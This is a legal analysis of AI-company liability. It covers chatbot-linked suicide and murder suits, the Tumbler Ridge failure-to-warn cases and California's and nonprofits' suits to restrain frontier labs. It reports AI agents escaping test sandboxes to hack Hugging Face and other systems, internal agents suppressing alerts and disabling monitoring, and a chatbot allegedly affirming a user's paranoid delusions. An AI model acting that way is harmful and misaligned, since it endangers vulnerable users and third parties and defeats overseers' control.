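Courts traditionally treated suicide as the victim's own choice, which broke the chain of causation. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a widow alleged that the defendants had deliberately humiliated her husband until he killed himself. A California appeals court let her sue. It held that defendants who intend to cause serious distress are liable if that distress is a substantial factor in a suicide. Defendants who are careless are liable only if they caused a mental state in which the victim could not control the impulse to commit suicide.

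Families suing AI companies mostly allege carelessness, so they need evidence about the victim's state of mind. That evidence can help them prove one part of causation but make the other harder to prove. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, are suing OpenAI and Sam Altman. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), the family says that police found no history of mental illness and identified long philosophical discussions with AI as a contributing factor. The lack of such a history leaves fewer other explanations for his death, which makes ChatGPT more likely to be a factual cause, but OpenAI can also use it to argue that he was able to control what he did.

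Some plaintiffs rely instead on California's crime of deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. A California judge agreed in early 2026 to group a dozen ChatGPT cases in San Francisco, including the Raines', and the Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that four of them invoke this law. Because the law exists to prevent people from encouraging suicide, the suicide itself can hardly break the chain of causation. But the plaintiffs must then show that someone acted deliberately, and a chatbot's words are poor evidence of what Altman intended.

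### The Soelberg murder-suicide

On 5 August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to GPT-4o. According to Legal Newsline, the suit brought for his estate alleges that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy, that his mother was spying on him and that she had tried to kill him.

The deaths led to two lawsuits in December 2025, both naming Altman as a defendant. Adams's estate is suing in state court over her killing, and Soelberg's is suing in federal court over his suicide. Hagens Berman, the law firm representing Soelberg's estate, also lists ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors as defendants. It alleges that OpenAI and its executives knowingly bypassed safety measures before releasing GPT-4o.

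OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Soelberg's suit because of the state suit. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He reasoned that whether GPT-4o caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's that way. Altman and the other defendants must therefore defend the case, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) reported, but Seeborg decided only that the two suits could run side by side. He did not rule on causation or on Altman's role, and no such ruling in either case had been reported by early December.

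The estates face different problems. Soelberg's mental health had been declining since 2018 and he had shown suicidal behaviour before, so OpenAI can argue that he might have killed himself without ChatGPT. But the same history makes it easier to argue that he could not control the impulse. Adams never chose to use the product, and messages that allegedly cast her as an enemy are much stronger evidence about her death than general flattery would be. However, her estate has to deal with the fact that a third party killed her.

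### A third party's crime

A criminal's deliberate act usually ends the liability of people who merely made the crime easier. They can still be liable if their conduct was careless because it risked that kind of crime. A claim that someone stayed silent faces another obstacle, because people generally have no duty to warn about a stranger's plans.

*Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) is the leading exception. A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained him, but nobody warned her, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists who know, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. It based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. Legislators have since narrowed therapists' liability.

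The families of the Tumbler Ridge victims are suing OpenAI. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in the small British Columbia town. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI's systems had flagged her account over conversations about gun violence, and the company closed it in June 2025 without telling the police. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for notifying police. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI eventually discovered. Altman later apologised for the company's failure to alert anyone about the first.

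Victims' families filed seven suits against OpenAI and Altman in California in April, alleging failure to warn and aiding and abetting, among other claims. Thirty more plaintiffs sued in September, alleging that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it had abandoned mediation. The province and the local school district then sued, and by November Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had 41 cases before her. Altman is the only executive whom press accounts name as a defendant, although the Government of British Columbia (2026) had promised to hold OpenAI "and its decision-makers" accountable.

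OpenAI and Altman told Corley on 18 November that *Tarasoff* does not apply because neither they nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. The plaintiffs' best answer is that the reasoning behind *Tarasoff* depends on what the defendant knew and could do about it, and OpenAI employed people to review threats. But OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, far more than a therapist has patients, and a duty to report every alarming conversation would send the police many false alarms.

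Even if OpenAI had a duty to call the police, the plaintiffs must show that a call in June 2025 would probably have prevented a shooting eight months later. That depends on what Canadian officers would have found and what the law allowed them to do. OpenAI also says that the shooter sent about three messages a day from November 2025, down from about 30, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. OpenAI can use these figures to argue that ChatGPT did not drive the attack, but they are weaker evidence that a call would have made no difference, because the police might have acted on a threat that named no target.

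The plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT's design was unsafe, a claim that doesn't depend on a duty to report. The shooter's ChatGPT logs are central to this claim. OpenAI and Altman fought to keep them secret, but on 3 December Corley ordered their release with narrow redactions, including for advice on making weapons. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes her view that a "central issue" is how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a troubled minor.

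Corley had not ruled on liability by 5 December, and was due on 17 December to hear OpenAI's request to move the litigation to British Columbia. To win against Altman, the plaintiffs would have to show that he took part in the decision about the account, set the threshold the reviewers applied, or approved the design that allegedly made the account's user more dangerous. His apology does not prove that he knew about the user in 2025.

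### A safeguard that someone else removed

In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory owner had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a young worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court held that the machine's manufacturer was not liable for the injury, even though the manufacturer knew what the owner had done. California's standard jury instruction is stricter, excusing manufacturers only if the modification was so extraordinary that they could not reasonably have foreseen it.

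This difference matters most for models that anyone can download. If Fenwick publishes such a model and a criminal retrains it to stop refusing dangerous requests, *Robinson* gives Fenwick a good defence in New York. In California, Nair would struggle to argue that the retraining was unforeseeable, because people have removed refusals from many downloadable models. A user who tricks a chatbot running on Fenwick's own servers has not altered a product that left its control, so the reasoning in *Robinson* applies poorly to that case.

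Staff inside the lab can also remove safeguards. If an engineer switches off a filter without telling Nair, Fenwick is liable for the engineer's carelessness, but Nair did not cause the harm by approving a test she reasonably believed had the filter on.

### Behaviour that nobody predicted

Negligence requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so a defendant can be liable even when the harm happens in a way nobody expected. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Scottish postal workers left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole and was badly burned in an unexpected explosion. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner*, an English court ruled for a factory whose worker dropped a cover into a vat of molten liquid. A splash was foreseeable, but nobody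 knew that the cover would react with the heat and make the vat erupt. American courts apply much the same test, and lawyers on each side try to describe the harm in whatever level of detail helps their case.

The two sides already describe the attack on Hugging Face differently. The Standard reports that California's attorney general called it "the predictable result" of OpenAI's culture, while OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". Both descriptions can be true. Nobody had seen agents take that route, but an agent trained to hack was always likely to hack someone if it got out. On that view the case is closer to *Hughes* than to *Doughty*, which would fit better if the model had created a new danger unrelated to its tests.

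OpenAI could not easily argue that its AI agents were third parties whose choices broke the chain of causation. According to a post in Techdirt's *negligence* archive, a federal appeals court ruled in August 2026 that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. The ruling concerns only that statute and does not settle which person at a company is responsible.

### Several developers whose models could have done it

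Sometimes a victim can prove that an AI model caused the harm but not whose model it was. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman blamed her tumours on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and she couldn't identify which one had made the pills her mother took. The California Supreme Court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved it could not have made those pills.

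If a court applied *Sindell*, which divides damages among manufacturers by their sales, a lab with 40% of the market would pay $4 million for a $10 million injury. But the pills in that case were interchangeable, whereas AI models differ in the information they can provide and the requests they refuse, and a company can often identify the model from its logs. The rule would be most useful if a criminal had run one of several similar downloadable models on a private computer. It would not apply to Nair, because she sells nothing herself.

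A different problem arises when everyone knows which model the attacker used, but a rival's would have helped just as much. Suppose that without Fenwick's model, people would have turned to its competitors, and the attack rate would have been 1.4% instead of 1.0%. Fenwick's model then adds only 0.1 percentage points to the 1.5% rate, and the probability that it caused a given attack falls to 7%. Every lab could make this argument, and the victim might lose to all of them. When two fires merge and either alone would have burned down the house, courts avoid that result by holding whoever started one of them liable. But a rival's unused model is more like a fire that nobody lit, so the same rule might not apply.

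### Section 230

Even a plaintiff who can prove causation may face a federal defence. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating an online service "as the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". It protects Facebook when one user defames another, and it can protect executives too. In *Klayman v. Zuckerberg* (2014), a federal appeals court relied on it to dismiss claims against Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg over pages that users had created.

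ChatGPT writes its own answers, so OpenAI has trouble attributing them to somebody else. In March 2026 a federal judge rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about fraudulent share advertisements, because Meta's generative AI had allegedly helped to word the advertisements. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, notes that the plaintiffs later lost because federal securities law overrode their claims. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter criticise the ruling, arguing that the output depends on what the user types and that the tool works the same way whatever the user's purpose. Their argument is stronger when a chatbot edits a threat the user has written than when it proposes a method of suicide.

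A separate ruling in August 2026 made the defence less useful in practice. The federal appeals court that covers California held that Section 230 protects companies from liability but not from being sued. Mike Masnick objects in Techdirt's *section 230* archive that Section 230's main benefit had been to end bad cases as early as possible. Longer cases give plaintiffs a better chance of reaching discovery.

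### The First Amendment

Publishers have often defeated injury claims by relying on the constitutional protection of speech. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after trusting a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that its publisher had no duty to check them. OpenAI similarly argues in the Tumbler Ridge cases that chatbot conversations are protected speech and that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product.

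The protection has limits. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a California radio station offered prizes to listeners who reached a travelling disc jockey first, and two teenagers racing to find the disc jockey forced another driver off the road, killing him. The California Supreme Court held the station liable and rejected its First Amendment defence. A chatbot that urges a particular user to act is more like that station than an encyclopedia.

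The best-known ruling on chatbots comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over Sewell Setzer's death. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let Character.AI assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. According to Futurism, she wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She left room for a better argument later, but the parties settled before an appeals court could review the question.

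Plaintiffs' lawyers also cite the social media cases. On 9 June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube, finding enough evidence that Instagram's design, apart from its content, had harmed a young user. Meta expects to win on appeal. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* predicts that plaintiffs suing AI companies will also focus on design. Design is harder to separate from content in a chatbot, because its design harms people largely through the words it produces.

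The two defences conflict, because the more OpenAI insists that ChatGPT's answers are its own protected speech, the harder it becomes to call them information from somebody else under Section 230. Neither defence fits naturally with the claim that OpenAI should have called the police. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a federal appeals court refused to apply Section 230 to a claim that a networking site for models knew two men were using it to find rape victims and failed to warn its users. Doe's claim concerned what the company knew and did not do, and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can describe OpenAI's decision to close an account and tell nobody in the same way.

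## Whether a court can act before a catastrophe happens

The Tumbler Ridge families, like most people suing AI companies, want damages for something that has already happened. The prospect of paying damages wouldn't deter a lab from risking human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect them. After a smaller catastrophe, the lab might be unable to pay.

A court can also act before a catastrophe happens. It can issue an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something), hear a government's public nuisance suit, or enforce a safety statute against a company that has not yet hurt anyone. In the autumn of 2026, Florida, four nonprofit groups and California each asked a state judge to restrict AI development. No rulings had been reported by early December.

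They all chose state courts, and the federal rules on standing give a private plaintiff good reason to.

### When a risk counts as an injury

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused, and that a court order could remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept foreigners' communications without individual warrants. They dealt with people the government was likely to watch, and some had begun flying abroad to talk in person. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they had no standing to sue. Their injury had to be "certainly impending", but it depended on several guesses, including that the government would target their contacts and would use this law to do it. The air fares did not count either, because people can't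 create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative harm. The Court has also accepted a "substantial risk" of harm in some cases, which is a little easier to show.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned a credit bureau that had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers because their names resembled names on a government list. The bureau had sent the false alerts for 1,853 of them to businesses. The other 6,332 could not recover damages, because their alerts had stayed in the bureau's files and the risk of harm had not materialized. The Court added that someone facing an imminent and substantial risk may still seek an injunction. A hospital that an escaped AI agent nearly disabled would therefore get no damages for the near miss, but it might get an injunction against the lab's next test.

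These tests for standing depend mainly on how likely the harm is, and much less on how large it would be. Suppose Fenwick AI, the imaginary lab run by Priya Nair, plans one experiment with a 60% chance of crashing a neighbour's server, causing $50,000 in damage, and another with a 0.1% chance of killing a million people. The expected harm is $30,000 from the first and 1,000 deaths from the second, yet the neighbour would have a much stronger claim to standing than the people the second experiment might kill.

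Plaintiffs are most likely to succeed when the risk already costs them money. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), growers of conventional alfalfa had standing to challenge the approval of a genetically modified variety because they would have to test their crops for contamination even if none occurred. A company that hosts other people's software could make a similar argument about the cost of keeping out AI agents. Hugging Face has already been attacked, but to get an injunction it would also have to show that another attack was likely. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop could not get an injunction against chokeholds because he couldn't show that they would probably choke him again.

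### The suit to stop the Large Hadron Collider

The closest precedent for a suit to prevent human extinction is *Sancho v. Department of Energy*. In March 2008 Walter Wagner, who had worked in radiation safety, and Luis Sancho, a writer, sued in federal court in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator beneath the French-Swiss border. They feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. The defendants were the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation, the American laboratory Fermilab and CERN, the European organisation that built the collider.

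No American statute prohibits dangerous physics experiments, so Wagner and Sancho relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an environmental review before any "major federal action". They wanted the collider kept off until the government had completed one. CERN's own scientists had published a safety review that June, arguing mainly that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth for billions of years at higher energies than the collider's without destroying anything.

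Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case on 26 September without deciding whether the collider was dangerous. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than a tenth of the cost, and did not control the machine, so there was no major federal action to review. The collider had circulated its first beam 16 days earlier and had since broken down for unrelated reasons.

Wagner appealed. In August 2010, after the collider had been smashing protons together for months, a federal appeals court ruled that he had no standing because he had alleged only "potential adverse consequences", and a speculative fear of harm does not count as an injury. The court added that any destruction of the Earth could not be attributed to the American government's failure to write a report, and that a ruling for Wagner would not affect CERN. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint the same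 year because the complainant had not coherently explained how the disaster would happen.

Much of this reasoning would not help an AI lab. CERN's physicists said their machine was safe, whereas several AI executives have said that their own products might end civilisation. AI agents have already broken out of tests and attacked strangers, while no collider had ever produced a black hole. The nonprofits and California have also sued the companies that run the experiments, in the state where most of them are based, so a judge's order would bind the people in control.

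An AI lab could still use the part of *Sancho* about speculative harm. The escapes so far have been break-ins to computer systems, and a plaintiff who fears extinction must explain how such break-ins would lead to it. A chief executive's warning is evidence that the danger is real, but not that it is imminent. Judges also have no equivalent of the cosmic-ray argument to settle the matter either way. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson suggested that a judge who can't follow the science should ask whether the people vouching for it stand to gain from the project and how often their safety arguments have changed. AI labs would do worse on that test than CERN, since their leaders own shares and compete to release products first.

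### The nonprofits' request for a freeze

On 12 November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco Superior Court. They want an immediate injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026).

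The nonprofits object to the companies building ever more capable systems that they neither understand nor control. Platkin LLP's complaint alleges that AI agents have already tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall around Georgia's vote counts. The nonprofits also object that the companies are starting to hand AI research to AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told CBS News that executives "keep racing" to build systems they admit they can't reliably control (*Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*).

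Their only claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law. The statute lets a court stop anyone who engages "or proposes to engage" in an unlawful or unfair business practice, so the plaintiffs don't have to wait for the catastrophe. According to Athrappully, the claim is that the companies are violating state policies that promote safe development of frontier AI, prevent public nuisances and protect computers from unauthorised access. The nonprofits also cite a state law that bars an AI developer from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

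Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, so the companies may argue that the nonprofits are trying to get around that limit. The state's courts have been fairly willing to allow such claims. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let private plaintiffs base an unfair-competition claim on a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under it.

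A private plaintiff must have "lost money or property" because of the practice it challenges. Voters added this requirement in 2004 to stop lawyers from suing businesses that had harmed none of their clients. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the immediate harms of advanced AI, according to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants*.

That argument comes from *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). Aetna, a health insurer, had threatened to drop doctors who referred patients outside its network. The association spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time advising doctors and countering the policy. The California Supreme Court held unanimously that staff time has economic value and that spending it can count as losing money or property. The organisation must be responding to a threat to its existing mission, and the cost of preparing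 the lawsuit does not count. Federal law is now much stricter. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a group cannot "spend its way into standing".

The Aetna ruling fits some of the four groups better than others. Heat Initiative campaigns on children's safety online, so it can more easily argue that rogue agents diverted it from other work. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to warn people about AI, so a judge may question whether its staff were diverted at all. The plaintiffs must also connect their losses to each company, and the hours they spent responding to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face do not show that Meta caused them any loss.

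If the companies moved the case to federal court and the judge found no standing, the case would usually go back to state court in San Francisco, because federal judges must return cases from state court if they lack jurisdiction over them.

The breadth of the order is a bigger problem than standing. A judge would have to decide what makes one model "more capable" than another, when a new model may be better at mathematics but worse at following instructions. California judges can also decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complicated questions of economic policy. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), an appeals court refused to review how a health plan paid its providers, saying that courts were poorly equipped to intervene in health care finance. The US Supreme Court was similarly cautious in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), rejecting a federal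 nuisance suit to cap power companies' carbon emissions. But in that case Congress had already authorized the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate emissions, and it has given no agency equivalent authority over frontier AI.

Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, says the court need only "apply existing law", according to Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. That describes the claim fairly but the remedy less so, since no American court is known to have frozen the most advanced work of a whole industry. The companies will also say that a freeze would let developers in China take the lead. An order covering all five companies would at least remove their fear of falling behind one another. CBS News reports that Altman, Amodei and Musk all voiced support for an industry-wide slowdown in October.

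Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Meta declined to comment on the suit and the other companies did not immediately respond.

### California's suit

Four days later, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in the same court. His position is stronger because, as the state's lawyer, he does not have to show that California lost money or property. He also requests less, since he does not ask the court to stop progress. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), his suit would force OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments.

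In his first claim, under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by saying it ran experiments under strict control and constant oversight when it was ignoring its own internal policies and removing safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous. He also alleges that the company let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. His second claim is that this way of developing and testing models is a public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that unsafe testing does too little good to justify the damage it could do to companies, public bodies and people online.

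Besides the Hugging Face hack, Bonta cites alleged incidents involving the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation, Australian government websites and OpenAI's own infrastructure, as well as more than 80 losses of control that he says OpenAI admitted. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites two of OpenAI's own publications, one disclosing that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and another finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. These publications are stronger evidence than a chief executive's remark about the end of the world, because they concern the controls that Bonta wants a judge to order.

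Bonta seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and the total depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, OpenAI would owe $400,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face's investigators recovered in the same way, OpenAI would owe $88 million. The deception claim could cost more, because courts can count each misleading message as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

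OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that every major lab has the same problem. He also told the Associated Press that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. Other labs' failures are no defence to a nuisance claim, though a judge may see them as a reason to leave the remedy to a law covering every lab. The new safeguards could matter more, because a court issues an injunction to prevent future harm and OpenAI can argue that it has already done what the state wants. Bonta's answer is the escape he alleges took place on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened security.

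How soon an order took effect would depend partly on its wording. In California an appeal generally suspends an order to take new steps, such as installing monitors, but leaves a plain prohibition in force. Just by appealing, OpenAI could therefore gain a year or more before it had to take some of the steps Bonta wants.

### Lead paint, opioids and escaped agents

Public nuisance law began as a way to deal with blocked roads and foul water. States have since stretched it to cover products, and courts disagree about how broadly it should apply.

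In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), ten California cities and counties won against three companies that had made lead paint or inherited the liabilities of firms that did. A California appeals court held the companies liable because they or their predecessors had promoted the paint for the insides of homes while knowing that it poisoned children. It said that selling a dangerous product, or failing to warn about it, would not have been enough. The court limited the cleanup order to homes built before 1951, and the companies eventually settled for $305 million. The case is useful to Bonta because the money was for removing lead before it poisoned more children, and the cities and counties did not have to prove that any particular house had made any particular child ill.

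Oklahoma's highest court reached the opposite conclusion in 2021. It voted 5–1 to reverse a trial judge's order that Johnson & Johnson pay $465 million to help address the state's opioid crisis, holding that nuisance law does not cover the making, marketing and sale of lawful products. The court reasoned that a bad product usually violates the rights of the individuals it injures rather than a right held by the public, that its maker loses control of it after the sale, and that the maker could face unlimited liability.

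Those objections apply better to Florida's nuisance count, which concerns the release of ChatGPT to the public, than to California's, which concerns experiments on OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI had not sold the research model to anyone, and the wrong Bonta alleges is the loss of control itself. An agent that escapes from a lab and damages a stranger's property is more like smoke from a factory than a pill sold by a pharmacy. The Oklahoma court's point about public rights is harder for him to answer, because Hugging Face is a private company. He would have to persuade the judge that so many people depend on connected computers that a threat to them interferes with a right of the whole community.

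Nuisance law can also take the severity of a threatened harm into account, which the federal standing tests hardly do. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close a licensed chemical-waste dump above an old coal mine and dig up what it had buried, though nobody had yet fallen ill. The majority thought it highly probable that the site would cause serious harm. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but would have required less certainty where the possible harm was more severe. A California judge who adopted his approach could give weight to a 1% risk of catastrophe. But Ryan wrote only for himself, and Illinois decisions do not bind California courts.

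### Florida asks to tie OpenAI to the mast

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had asked for a broader order on 28 September, in the lawsuit he brought in June. The order would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. It would also keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, prevent the chatbot from using the first person, and require a warning at every login, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026).

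Uthmeier's main argument is that OpenAI has already agreed with him. Days earlier, Altman had told the UN Security Council that AI companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that humans will keep control. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes the motion's claim that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". But Altman was asking for rules that apply to everyone, and he did not consent to an injunction by supporting regulation. OpenAI replied, as it later would to Texas, that policies should cover the whole industry.

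The legal standard is more promising for Uthmeier. People seeking a temporary injunction normally have to show that they would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. Uthmeier argues that a state enforcing a consumer statute that authorises injunctions only has to show that it will probably win. If the court accepts this, it could act without deciding how likely a catastrophe is. But the state would have to win its consumer protection claim, and a finding that OpenAI oversold ChatGPT's safety would justify an order about advertising much more easily than one about training the next model.

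Geography is another weakness in Florida's request. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* points out that the statute makes an injunction "effective throughout the state", while OpenAI trains its models elsewhere. A judge in Highlands County clearly can tell OpenAI how to treat teenagers in Florida, but an order controlling what it does in California would test both the statute and the constitutional limits on one state's power to regulate business in another.

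OpenAI had announced on 25 September that it had paused training, testing and other tool use by its most capable models, after an agent reached a public chatbot through a gap in its sandbox. A company can't normally escape an injunction by stopping voluntarily, because it could start again once the case was over. But the pause weakens any claim that the court had to act within days. Uthmeier's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October have instead asked for orders barring it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, which would be very hard for a judge to check.

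### Executives whom nobody has sued

Uthmeier's motion applies to Altman personally. Neither of the November complaints names an executive, though both accuse the companies' leaders of knowing about the danger. That omission matters less for an injunction than for damages, because a company can obey an order only through the people who run it, so the law requires them to comply too. The Supreme Court wrote in *Wilson v. United States* (1911) that a command to a corporation is "in effect a command to those who are officially responsible" for its affairs.

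Under federal rules, an injunction binds the company's officers, employees and agents, and anyone who actively helps them, once they have actual notice of it. California law is much the same. An officer who knows about an order and is able to obey it, but deliberately does not, is in contempt of court. In California, each act of contempt can bring up to five days in jail and a fine of up to $1,000, and a judge can jail someone for longer to make them do something within their power. Anyone who intentionally violates an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law also risks a civil penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately.

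An injunction against a company can lead a court to examine its executives' conduct. The games company Epic sued Apple but none of its executives, and in 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers issued an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law that required Apple to let app developers direct customers to other ways of paying. In April 2025 she found Apple in contempt for wilfully evading the order. She wrote that the chief executive, Tim Cook, "chose poorly" when he sided with the finance team over a senior executive who had urged compliance. She also found that Alex Roman, a vice-president of finance, had lied under oath, and asked federal prosecutors to consider criminal contempt charges against him and Apple. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding later that year. Cook received no penalty, and no charge against Roman is publicly known.

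An injunction makes it easier to hold an AI executive to account because it simplifies the evidence. If a judge had ordered Fenwick to keep its agents off the internet and Nair had approved a test that put them there, whoever brought the case would need to prove that she knew about the order and chose to break it, but not that she foresaw an attack on a hospital or that her decision caused it. The order must be clear, however, because courts do not punish people for misreading a vague one. An order that said "No test on a machine connected to the internet" would be enforceable, but if it restricted only "more capable" models, Nair could argue for months about whether a new model was more capable than the last.

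Naming an executive from the start would still add something.

| | Executive not named in the suit | Executive named and held liable |
|---|---|---|
| While running the company | Must obey the order after learning of it | Must obey the order |
| After moving to another lab | Generally free of it, unless helping the old company evade it | Still bound, if the order covers personal conduct |
| Penalties for past violations in California | None | Up to $2,500 each |
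| Before judgment | A witness | A party, who must answer the allegations and can contest them |

Adding Altman to California's suit would make a trivial financial difference, costing him $200,000 on the count of 80 violations. It matters more that an order against Altman could still apply to him at a new company, whereas an order against OpenAI would not, because founders in this industry regularly leave one lab to start another.

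California law would have allowed Bonta to name Altman as a defendant. In *People v. Toomey* (1984), an appeals court upheld penalties under the Unfair Competition Law against the president of a company that sold discount coupons, because he had controlled the deceptive practices and permitted them to continue. Bonta would have needed evidence that Altman personally took part in the misleading statements or the unsafe tests, and he says OpenAI has given him only a few dozen redacted messages. He can sue the company now, use discovery to find out who approved the tests, and substitute that person for one of the 100 unnamed "Doe" defendants if the evidence supports it.

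## What happened to executives after earlier corporate disasters

If California's attorney general ever names an individual in place of an unnamed defendant in the OpenAI case, he will have to decide how senior that person should be. Supporters of personal liability assume that it can reach a company's most senior leaders and that the threat of it makes them more careful. No AI case has tested either assumption, but earlier corporate disasters offer some evidence on both.

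The table covers nine well-known disasters chosen to show different ways such cases end, so it can't be used to estimate a conviction rate.

| Disaster | Harm | Person and rank | Legal theory | Outcome | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut Corporation of America, 2008–09 | Nine deaths, perhaps 22,000 illnesses | Stewart Parnell, owner and president | Fraud, adulterated food, obstruction | 28 years in prison | Parnell, with his liberty |
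| Upper Big Branch mine, 2010 | 29 deaths | Don Blankenship, chief executive of Massey Energy | Conspiracy to break mine-safety rules | One year in prison, $250,000 fine | Blankenship; the company had to advance his legal costs |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 11 deaths, largest US oil spill | Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, well-site managers | Manslaughter, water pollution | Manslaughter charges failed; jury cleared Kaluza of pollution; probation for Vidrine | Vidrine, $50,000 |
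| Volkswagen diesel, 2015 | About 11 million cars with cheating software | Oliver Schmidt, head of a US environmental office | Conspiracy, Clean Air Act | Seven years in prison, $400,000 fine | Schmidt |
| | | Martin Winterkorn, chief executive | Fraud; breach of duty to the company | Criminal trial halted; civil settlement | Winterkorn, €11.2 million; insurers far more |
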